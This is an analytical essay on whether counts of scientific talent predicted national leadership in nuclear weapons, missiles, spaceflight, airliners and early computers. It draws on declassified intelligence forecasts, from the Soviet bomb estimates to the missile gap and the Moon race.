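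In fact, Germany gave up any serious attempt at a bomb in the same month that Compton wrote, after its scientists concluded that separating the type of uranium needed was too difficult in wartime. Heisenberg later said that nuclear research had cost about 5 million marks, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets. At the pre-war exchange rate, 5 million marks was $2 million, about a thousandth of what the United States spent on its bomb. Heisenberg had reasons to play down the effort, but even if the true figure was five times higher, the spending gap is too large for the quality of the physicists to explain.

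The Allies learned this from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed their armies across Europe. According to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists in Italy told the team that a German bomb would probably take at least ten years. The team found better evidence in Strasbourg in November 1944, in the papers of German nuclear scientists. These scientists were still doing early reactor experiments in August 1944 and had not separated a useful amount of uranium. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit calling the documents "irrefutable".

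German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they had neither the enriched uranium nor the plutonium needed for a bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, is therefore wrong to write that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him.

### Why Germany did not build one

Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build a bomb. Goudsmit blamed the Nazis for expelling Jewish physicists and giving university posts to party loyalists. At Munich, for example, a man who did not believe in modern physics succeeded Arnold Sommerfeld, one of its great teachers. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), which is sympathetic to Heisenberg, argues that he had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible but beyond Germany's means during the war, and that he was glad to be spared a moral choice.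 The journalist Thomas Powers went further and argued that Heisenberg deliberately held the project back.

The sabotage claim is the weakest of these. After Germany surrendered, the British secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house in England. When Heisenberg heard about the bombing of Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe the bomb was nuclear, then greatly overestimated how much uranium it needed. If he had worked out how to build a bomb and hidden what he knew, he would probably have been less confused.

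The low priority of the work is better documented than anyone's motives. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, a June 1942 meeting between Heisenberg and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, confirmed an earlier decision to keep nuclear research small. The American record also suggests that priority mattered more than talent. By November 1941 the United States had spent only about $300,000 on fission research, although most of the émigré physicists who later worked on its bomb had already arrived. A year later it had much the same physicists, but the government had decided to build factories.

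Forecasting from reputation in physics would have wrongly favored Germany, whereas simply choosing the largest economy would have correctly identified the United States. Reputation was misleading partly because it was out of date. Germany's Nobel Prizes reflected where scientists had worked in the 1920s, and many of the best had since left. A count of where physicists lived in 1941 would have made Germany look much less threatening.

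### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American intelligence published its first forecast of a Soviet bomb on 31 October 1946. The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA the following year, expected one between 1950 and 1953 and described such forecasts as "educated guesswork". In December 1947 the office doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953 and was almost certain that it could not do so before 1951.

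The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to President Truman in July, described mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agency repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

On 3 September, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA office issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr (2009), who collected the declassified documents, attributes this to how little contact the office's analysts had with scientific intelligence.

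Other people made very different forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told Congress after the war that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, adds that Truman thought the Soviets would never succeed. Most scientists who spoke publicly expected a Soviet bomb much sooner. A committee led by the physicist James Franck said it would take three or four years at most, and the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate it would take three. In *How Close Is the Danger?* (1946), the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could repeat the American work in roughly five years.

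| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 | 2 to 14 months too early |
| Langmuir | November 1945 | Late 1948 | About 9 months too early |
| Groves | Late 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About 1951 | 1 or 2 years too late |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
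| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 | More than 3 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly fair for the earliest date it gave, which was about ten months late, but not for the date it called most probable. The CIA's first forecast, from 1946, was more accurate than those it made over the next three years.

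The scientists' successful forecasts call for some caution, because many of them wanted international control of nuclear weapons, and predicting a short American monopoly strengthened their case. But they also had good reasons for their forecasts. They knew Soviet physicists from laboratories in Europe. Yuly Khariton, for example, had taken a doctorate at Cambridge, and Pyotr Kapitsa had worked there for more than ten years. They also argued that Hiroshima had revealed the most important secret, that a bomb would work.

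### How the CIA arrived at 1953

Soviet security was too tight for the analysts to follow the project directly, so they started with uranium, because they thought geology would show how much the Soviet Union had. The United States and its allies controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium. Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. From pre-war surveys, the analysts estimated in June 1947 that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground.

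The analysts next estimated how far the project had advanced. They believed that it had made, at most, enough uranium metal for a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The United States had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". They expected ore shortages and Western export controls to slow the work, so they put the most probable date at 1953.

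American experience was a very accurate guide to the timing of this stage of the work, although Steury argues that it did not provide a valid timetable for the Soviet project. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The analysts' earliest possible date was too late mainly because they did not know that the reactor was already running. The much larger error in their most probable date came from the delay they added.

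They had good evidence against that delay. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a factory there had begun making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Steury says that so much calcium of that purity could have had no other use. Wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures, and shipping papers showed three railway cars of calcium leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow in July 1947.

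That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up the uranium in the CIA's estimate in less than four years. The analysts noticed the conflict and trusted the geological estimate. They could have concluded instead that the Soviet government, which presumably knew its own mines, had more uranium than estimated.

The CIA's own uranium figures also did not justify predicting a long delay before the first Soviet bomb. The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, and the reactor that made the plutonium for the Soviet test held around 150 tons. One reactor was enough for the first bomb, though the shortage might have limited how many bombs the country could build.

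The analysts were also watching heavy water, which was the wrong material. A reactor of this kind needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale but did not know that it had chosen graphite. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb project, had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

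### Was the mistake about people, ore or spies?

The answer depends on whose forecast is used. Groves's mistake was mostly in how he judged Soviet people and industry. In May 1945 a DuPont official told him that mechanics at a Moscow ammonia plant were so unskilled that they let machinery "pound itself to death". The president of DuPont said the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford in Washington State, even with the basic plans. DuPont had built Hanford in 27 months. The first Soviet plutonium reactor took about two years to build.

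An executive from Union Carbide estimated ten years for a different type of plant, which enriched uranium. That estimate may have been reasonable, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and did not need such a plant. Groves was therefore counting the time needed to copy the entire American project, which had pursued several routes to a bomb at once.

The CIA's main error was misjudging the Soviet Union's supply of uranium ore. Its analysts knew that Soviet officials had recruited capable German specialists, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and a team of uranium producers under Nikolaus Riehl, but concluded that a lack of good ore cancelled out this advantage. They did not know that the Soviet Union was already mining uranium in the Urals, and its low-grade ore was usable, though it took longer to process. The Soviet Union had also seized uranium in Germany, which Soviet scientists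 later said saved about a year.

Espionage made the error larger. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb's design. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the American project. Without the stolen information and the German uranium, the test might have been delayed by up to three years, to August 1952. Even then, the CIA's most probable date would have been almost a year too late.

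Low opinions of Soviet science may have had a more indirect effect. Houghton argues that they made American leaders feel they had plenty of time, so they let their wartime atomic intelligence organisation fall apart. Steury's finding that none of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA office wrote from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb supports this. But that office was also busy with crises in Berlin and Italy, so low opinions of Soviet science were probably only part of the reason.

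Knowing Soviet physicists helped the American scientists make better forecasts, but many of the same people had earlier made badly wrong forecasts about Germany because they knew physicists there. They were right both times that the foreign scientists were capable. However, the Soviet government made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima and the German government never did, and the Americans could not have inferred that difference from the physicists' ability.

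### China in 1964

American intelligence also had to forecast the Chinese bomb, and by then it had satellite photographs. In December 1960, the agencies estimated that China would most probably test a device in 1963, but possibly as early as 1962 or as late as 1964. They became less sure as the date approached.

On 26 August 1964, US intelligence analysts issued a special estimate on whether China was about to test a nuclear bomb. New photographs had convinced them that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they believed China did not yet have enough material for a bomb, and concluded that it would probably not test one until after the end of the year. China tested a bomb at Lop Nor on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate.

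The forecast was wrong by only a few months, and the agencies had said clearly that a test in 1964 was possible. They were again wrong about the material, expecting China to use plutonium and looking for enough reactors to make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they did not think was ready. The test site was the better indicator, since a government has little reason to prepare one years before it has a bomb.

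China's talent would have been a poor predictor of this outcome. China had some excellent physicists, and the Soviet Union had supplied equipment for the Lanzhou plant. But in 1964 China was far behind West Germany, Japan, Canada, Sweden and Italy in scientific research per head and in most modern industries, and none of those five countries has built a nuclear weapon.

### Measuring which countries could build a bomb

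Political scientists have tried to measure this kind of ability, which they call latent nuclear capacity, for every country. Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984) was an early attempt. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke adapted it in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), giving each country up to seven points, one for each of these components:

| People | Materials and industry |
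|---|---|
| Metallurgists | Uranium deposits |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric acid production |
| Nuclear engineers, physicists and chemists | Electricity production |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | |

Four of the index's seven components are kinds of expertise. Few countries published suitable counts of experts, so the researchers inferred expertise from what a country made or operated. For example, they took a research reactor that had run for several years as evidence of nuclear engineers. The index therefore cannot separate the effect of talent from that of industry. It also gives one point for any sufficient supply of a skill, so a country with a few dozen nuclear physicists can get the same point as one with thousands.

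Jo and Gartzke found that countries with more technological capacity were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, and that threats to a country's security also mattered. Meyer had tested the idea that countries build the bomb simply because they become able to, and found that political and military motives were a better explanation.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach used a stricter measure in *Almost Nuclear* (2015). They counted only countries that had built plants to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, which are the hardest steps towards a bomb. Thirty-one countries did so between 1939 and 2012, and ten of them acquired nuclear weapons. A forecaster who predicted that all 31 would build a bomb would have been wrong about 21 of them, and less accurate than one who predicted that none would.

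All ten countries that built nuclear weapons are among the 31, but this is almost true by definition, because a country cannot make its own bomb without one of these materials. The measure is most useful for ruling countries out. It may also exaggerate how many came close, since some of the plants were only laboratory-sized. A measure of talent alone would presumably include even more countries that never built a bomb, because far more countries have nuclear physicists than have enrichment plants.

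### Capable countries that chose not to build

Canada took part in the wartime bomb project and had one of the world's most powerful research reactors by 1947, but never started a weapons programme of its own. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Sweden researched nuclear weapons for years, then gave up the work and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Japan has had the skills, reactors and plutonium for decades but has not built a weapon. Pakistan and North Korea had much weaker science and industry, but tested bombs in 1998 and 2006 respectively.

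These cases are a problem for any forecast based on talent, because a country has to try to build a bomb as well as being able to. The chance that it gets one can be written as

P(bomb) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Talent mostly affects a country's chance of succeeding if it tries to build a bomb. Suppose a rich, well-protected country has a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries but only a 10% chance of trying, so its overall chance is 9%. A poorer country that feels threatened might have a 50% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of trying, so its overall chance is 30%. A ranking by talent would put the rich country first, even though the poorer one is more than three times as likely to build a bomb.

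The two terms may even move in opposite directions. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) found that economic development made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons up to a point, then less likely. It also found that countries without a great power's protection were more likely to pursue the bomb. Many of the countries with the most scientists are rich American allies, so their talent is partly a sign that they have less need for a bomb. The United States also pressed two allies, South Korea and Taiwan, to stop weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s.

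Countries that choose not to build nuclear weapons also make it hard to tell when a talent-based forecast has failed. Someone who predicted in 1970 that Japan's physicists would eventually give it a bomb could still claim that the prediction was just early. This problem is worse than choosing the wrong lag between talent and weapons, because a country that never tries has no lag to measure.

Forecasts that relied heavily on capability have tended to predict too many nuclear powers. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975 if arms control failed. By then six countries had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them, and India had tested a device in 1974. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could explain part of the difference. But Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014), a study of American intelligence on foreign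 nuclear programmes, also found more overestimates than underestimates. The Soviet test of 1949, which came earlier than American intelligence expected, was therefore not typical.

Designing a simple bomb may also take only a few skilled people. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design one using only public information. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but they did not have to make the plutonium, which is harder and more expensive. Libya spent years buying equipment to enrich uranium but had too few people who could make it work, and it gave up in 2003 without coming close to a bomb. A shortage of skilled people can therefore be a good reason to expect failure, though having many of them is little help in predicting whether a country will try.

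## Did talent predict the leaders in rockets, spaceflight and aircraft?

A single successful test makes a country a nuclear power, but in aerospace countries keep competing for decades after one of them achieves a first. Aerospace forecasts can therefore be checked against both which country was first and which stayed ahead.

### What Eisenhower knew before Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. American newspapers and politicians accused the CIA of giving no warning. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) uses declassified documents to show that this was false. It was published in the CIA's own journal, but the forecasts it quotes are dated and specific. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, wrote that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years. In December 1955 the intelligence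 agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple one by 1958, and in March 1957 they said it could do so that year.

Information about talent played only a small part in these warnings. The CIA had followed the careers of Soviet scientists since 1948, and in April 1955 its analysts noted that six of them had joined an official commission on space travel. A national headcount could not have shown what particular scientists were working on. The other clues were public Soviet statements, what the CIA knew about Soviet missiles and, from April 1957, signs that a launch was coming. Herbert Scoville, who ran the agency's scientific intelligence, later said the forecast rested partly on the general ability of Soviet science and partly on the missile work.

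The analysts had much more trouble with the date. They could not tell whether the activity in April meant a missile test or a satellite. In July the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come in September or October, which was correct. But on 30 September, four days before the launch, it circulated a report suggesting that no launch was imminent.

A CIA review in 1958 admitted that the agency had said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957, not that it would. Bissell had judged the two countries about equally capable, so an estimate of capability could not have shown which would be first. The American government largely determined the outcome in 1955 by choosing the Navy's Vanguard project over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard offered better scientific instruments, and Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite separate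 from secret missile work, but two stages of Vanguard's rocket were still under development. After Sputnik, the government let the Army proceed, and it launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958.

The Soviet lead in large rockets was nevertheless real. Sputnik 1 weighed 84 kilograms, while the first American satellite weighed 14. The Soviets led partly because their hydrogen bombs were heavier than American ones, so their engineers had to build a bigger missile to carry them, and that missile was also an excellent space launcher. A forecaster who compared the two countries' weapons scientists would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their rockets.

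### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. After its first successful test, in August 1957, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States.

| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | Estimated Soviet ICBM strength |
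|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers (Air Force about 50) |

The true number in 1961 was about half a dozen at most. The agencies' figures come mainly from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which concedes that even the last estimate was somewhat high. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM at only one operational base because the missile was unwieldy and needed a huge amount of supporting equipment. The gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

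The largest figures began as estimates of what Soviet industry could do. In 1958 the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 ICBMs in service in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The analysts chose these numbers "arbitrarily" and did not mean them as a forecast of Soviet stockpiles, according to a footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. Politicians and journalists then compared such estimates of Soviet capacity with the number of missiles the United States planned to build.

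By 1960 the analysts were forecasting deployment, still with almost no direct evidence of it. They knew from test flights that the missile worked. They believed that Soviet factories could produce it and that Soviet leaders would want several hundred to overcome American superiority in bombers. From this they inferred a large and steady build-up. Yet they acknowledged in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that in August 1960 they could identify no troops training to use ICBMs and no operational launch site outside the test range. They attributed this to Soviet secrecy. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of evidence was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

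Who was right depends on how much of the country the United States had photographed. Suppose the Soviet Union had 20 missile bases placed at random across the likely areas. If photographs covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing every base would be 0.9²⁰, about 12%. If they covered half, it would be 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. Finding no bases was therefore fairly weak evidence while the United States relied on occasional spy-plane flights, although even a 12% chance should have made the analysts less confident. The first fully successful Corona reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they most expected to find ICBMs, and they cut their estimate sharply.

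Bird and Bird also blame self-interest. The Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, would get more money if the Soviet threat looked larger. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so they had a reason to guess low. This probably explains some of the spread between the services, but not why the CIA, which didn't buy missiles, expected three times as many Soviet launchers as the Army and Navy did.

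The agencies were right that the Soviet Union could build missiles. In September 1961 they estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and new photographs strongly supported that figure. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. An accurate count of Soviet rocket engineers would not have helped them predict that choice.

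The forecasts improved greatly once the agencies had photographs. In 1960 they had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 launchers (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) or 700 (Air Force) by mid-1963. In September 1961 the agencies lowered the figure to between 75 and 125, except for the Air Force, which predicted 250. The Soviet Union had roughly 100 by the end of 1963.

### Forecasting a Soviet Moon landing

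In April 1961, the month Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could land people on the Moon no earlier than about 1969. They had no evidence of a Soviet Moon-landing programme, because no such programme existed. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, they assumed one must be under way because the Moon was the obvious next goal. Two years later, the CIA's estimates board still thought it more likely than not that the Soviet Union would try to beat the United States to the Moon or compete closely with it.

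Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, disagreed. In the summer of 1963 he drafted a report that found no evidence of a Soviet Moon landing programme, but the agency did not publish it. The draft was right, since Nikita Khrushchev approved a landing only in the summer of 1964, three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to one. Stevens suspected that a superior, Albert Wheelon, had blocked the report to protect NASA's budget. Wheelon did not remember doing so and said that such an important conclusion would have needed firmer evidence.

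Stevens later admitted to having relied too much on NASA as a model, expecting a serious Soviet programme to go through the same visible steps. Analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for the assumption that a foreign programme will follow the path and timetable of one's own. This did no harm in 1963, when there was no programme to detect, but it contributed to an error in the second draft, in 1964. Stevens mistook a vast new launch complex for the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, for part of a space-station project.

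From 1965, US intelligence agencies judged the Moon race well. That October, a CIA panel concluded that if the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon, it was "from 0 to 18 months behind" the United States, according to The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon*. In March 1967 the agencies put the earliest possible Soviet landing in mid-to-late 1969 and the most likely date in 1970 or 1971. According to the annotations to *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, this estimate matched the Soviet schedule at the time. The agencies based it on satellite photographs of the launch complex and on the tests that a new rocket and spacecraft would still need.

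They also wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the technical and economic resources to carry out all its space projects at once, so it would have to slow or drop some. That judgement was more perceptive than any comparison of the two countries' engineers. But the agencies were too optimistic about Soviet prospects, since no cosmonaut ever reached the Moon. In June 1969 they reported no evidence of major technical trouble in the lunar programme, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*. The first N1 had failed in flight four months earlier, and American surveillance had apparently missed the failure.

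Talent data can also miss experts who work in secret. In December 1964, CIA analysts listed dozens of Soviet institutes and more than 100 researchers in space medicine, but mentioned Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik and Gagarin's flight, only once. The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968* explains that doctors published their work, while rocket engineers worked in secret design bureaus. A count of the scientists visible from abroad would therefore have missed most of the people a Moon landing depended on.

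### Why the Soviet Union lost the race

The Soviet Union had plenty of engineers and the most experience in space, but it started late and spent less. In August 1964 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had spent $6 billion to $10 billion on space so far, and that the United States had spent substantially more. The estimate is in declassified papers on The Black Vault, a document website.

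The Soviet Union also divided its effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* describes how Korolev and a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomey, had competing plans for flights to the Moon. The government funded two projects with different rockets, one to fly around the Moon and one to land on it. Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, over which propellants to use. For the N1, Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau mostly made aircraft engines and had little experience with large rocket engines. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the first stage needed 30 of them. Korolev died in January 1966, before the rocket was finished.

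NASA fired the complete first stage of its Saturn V Moon rocket on the ground before launching it. The Soviet programme had no test stand large enough for the first stage of its own Moon rocket, the N1, so its engineers discovered the faults in flight. All four N1 launches failed. In July 1969, less than three weeks before the American landing, a stray piece of metal entered an engine's oxygen pump, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*. The government halted the project in 1974, when a fifth launch was planned for the end of that year.

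The engineers were clearly good enough. In the 1990s an American company bought dozens of Kuznetsov's leftover engines, and some of them powered the American Antares rocket from 2013. Glushko's old bureau built the main engine of another American rocket, the Atlas V. The Soviet Union designed some of the best rocket engines in the world but failed to combine them into a working Moon rocket, which required money, testing and one authority able to settle disputes between designers.

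Being first in space also predicted little about who would lead later. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, put the first person in orbit, carried out the first spacewalk and made the first soft robotic landing on the Moon, but the United States landed people there first. The Soviet Union then launched the first space station in 1971. Between the Space Shuttle's retirement in 2011 and 2020, the United States could send astronauts to orbit only by buying seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft.

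### Airliners

Civil aircraft are a better test of lasting leadership, because airlines choose between products and sales figures are public. In their 1956 estimate of Soviet science, the US intelligence agencies rated Soviet aeronautical research as generally equal to American research. Soviet airliners were good evidence for this rating. The Soviet Union put the Tu-104 jet airliner into service that September, two years before the Boeing 707. The British Comet had flown passengers earlier but was out of service after fatal accidents, so the Tu-104 was the only jet airliner carrying passengers for two years. The Soviet Union also flew the first supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, in December 1968, two months before the Anglo-French Concorde.

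Neither the Tu-104 nor the Tu-144 succeeded commercially. Soviet factories built about 200 Tu-104s, and the only foreign buyer was Czechoslovakia, which took six. Boeing, by contrast, sold the 707 on every inhabited continent. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months. Later Soviet airliners did better (factories built about 1,000 Tu-154s), but they sold mostly to allies and to countries that could pay in goods or on easy credit.

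Politics explains some of this, since few Western airlines would have risked depending on Moscow for spare parts. But when Russian airlines became free to choose in the 1990s, they bought Boeing and Airbus aircraft too. Soviet airliners burned more fuel, their engines needed overhauls more often, and their makers had no worldwide repair network. Soviet planners had rewarded factories for the number of aircraft they delivered, not for low running costs. Even if the agencies were right about the quality of Soviet research in 1956, that quality was a poor guide to exports.

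Predicting that the United States would stay ahead worked much better, but not forever. Airbus, which France and West Germany founded in 1970 with state support, delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025.

Brazil best supports the view that a few well-trained people can matter more than how many a country has in total. In 1950 its air force opened an engineering school, the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, whose first head came from MIT. The school trained only about 100 engineers a year. In 1969 the government founded an aircraft company, Embraer, under one of its graduates, Ozires Silva, and supported it with military orders. Embraer is now the third-largest maker of passenger jets and the leader in those with around 70 to 130 seats. It designs the aircraft but buys engines from American manufacturers, so Brazil did not need experts in every part of the technology.

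No national count of engineers in 1970 would have identified Brazil as a future leader in aircraft. Japan had far more engineers, yet Mitsubishi cancelled its own regional jet in 2023, after 15 years of work, without delivering one. A forecaster who knew about the Brazilian school would have had better evidence, but might well also have picked Indonesia. B. J. Habibie, an engineer with long experience in the German industry, led Indonesia's state aircraft company, which sent many young engineers abroad to train. The company flew its own 50-seat airliner in 1995. Three years later, during the Asian financial crisis, the government agreed to stop funding the project, and the aircraft never entered service.

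China has many more engineers than Brazil or Indonesia, and its C919 competes directly with the best-selling Airbus and Boeing models. The government started the programme in 2008, 15 years before the aircraft entered service. Its maker, COMAC, delivered fewer than 20 in 2025, while Airbus delivered almost 800 airliners. The C919 uses French-American engines. Airbus and Boeing use versions of the same model, so buying them is not in itself a sign of weakness. But in May 2025 the United States suspended exports of the engines to COMAC during a trade dispute, and only restored them in July. China has plenty of engineers to design an airliner, but until the engine it is testing is ready, American officials can stop production of the C919 by blocking engine exports.

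### Who leads in space launch today

The American company SpaceX dominates space launch. It made 165 of the world's roughly 320 orbital launches in 2025. About three-quarters of its launches carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink, so the total overstates its share of the market for outside customers, though it leads that market too. SpaceX is also the only company that routinely lands and reuses the main stage of an orbital rocket.

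Twenty years earlier, neither the number of engineers nor the simple baseline predicted that the United States would lead. The graduate figures come from Duke University's recount of bachelor's degrees in engineering and computing for 2004, which had no figure for Russia.

| Country | Graduates in 2004 | Orbital launches in 2005 | Orbital launches in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 351,537 | 5 | About 90 |
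| United States | 137,437 | 12 | More than 170 |
| India | 112,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Russia | – | 26 | 17 |

A forecaster who chose the country with the most graduates would have picked China, and one who chose the current leader would have picked Russia. The American position looked weak for several more years, and American companies made no commercial launches in 2011. But a forecaster who chose the country with the largest space budget would have correctly picked the United States, whose government was spending more on space than all other governments combined.

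That money helped SpaceX directly. The company had only about 160 employees in late 2005, and its first three rockets failed. In December 2008, three months after SpaceX's first successful launch, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015 and reused one in 2017. The national supply of talent also helped, because SpaceX could hire engineers trained at older American aerospace firms. But Boeing and Lockheed Martin recruited from the same supply and did not develop a reusable rocket.

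Graduate counts were a better guide to which countries would rise. China went from five launches in 2005 to about 90 in 2025 and is now clearly second. But India, which had almost as many graduates as the United States in the recount, still launches only a few rockets a year.

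## Did talent predict the leaders in computers and chips?

Countries build rockets and airliners in small numbers, often for a government that will pay whatever they cost. To lead in computers, a country has usually had to make them by the thousand, sell them to ordinary businesses and supply the software. The Soviet Union is a good test of how much mathematical talent helps with this, because it had some of the world's best mathematicians and built its first computers only slightly later than the West.

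### The Soviet Union's early start

In 1951 Soviet engineers finished the MESM, the first computer in continental Europe to store its program in its own memory. Britain had built such a machine in 1949 and the United States in 1950. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to produce a computer in series. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, judges that the MESM was close to the best technology of its time. A forecaster in the early 1950s could therefore reasonably have expected the Soviet Union to be one of the leaders.

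By 1970 the Soviet Union was far behind. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that Soviet factories made about 800 computers that year, compared with 16,000 in the United States. It says Soviet scientists had devised computers almost as early as Western scientists, but industry had not kept up in quantity or quality. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, New York Times articles emphasised Soviet advances in the 1950s but a computing "gap" by the late 1960s.

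Goodman attributes much of the gap to what each country wanted computers for. American companies that already sold cash registers and punched-card machines found that businesses would buy computers for payrolls and records. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union had no comparable business-machine industry, and its planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation. Over about 15 years, its factories made perhaps 3,000 machines of an important military and industrial model, the M-20, and its successor. Even the armed forces, which could have demanded better machines, didn't make them a priority.

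Having good mathematicians may have made these weaknesses easier to tolerate. Soviet computers came with little software, but a capable scientist, unlike a factory bookkeeper, could write a small program in machine code. In a sample of 1,220 Soviet installations, the CIA found that at least 60% of the computers probably did scientific work, and that scientists had much less trouble using them than financial offices did.

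### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. It persuaded five Eastern European allies to join the project, known as Ryad. Copying a proven design reduced the technical risk and gave the Soviet bloc access to software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars.

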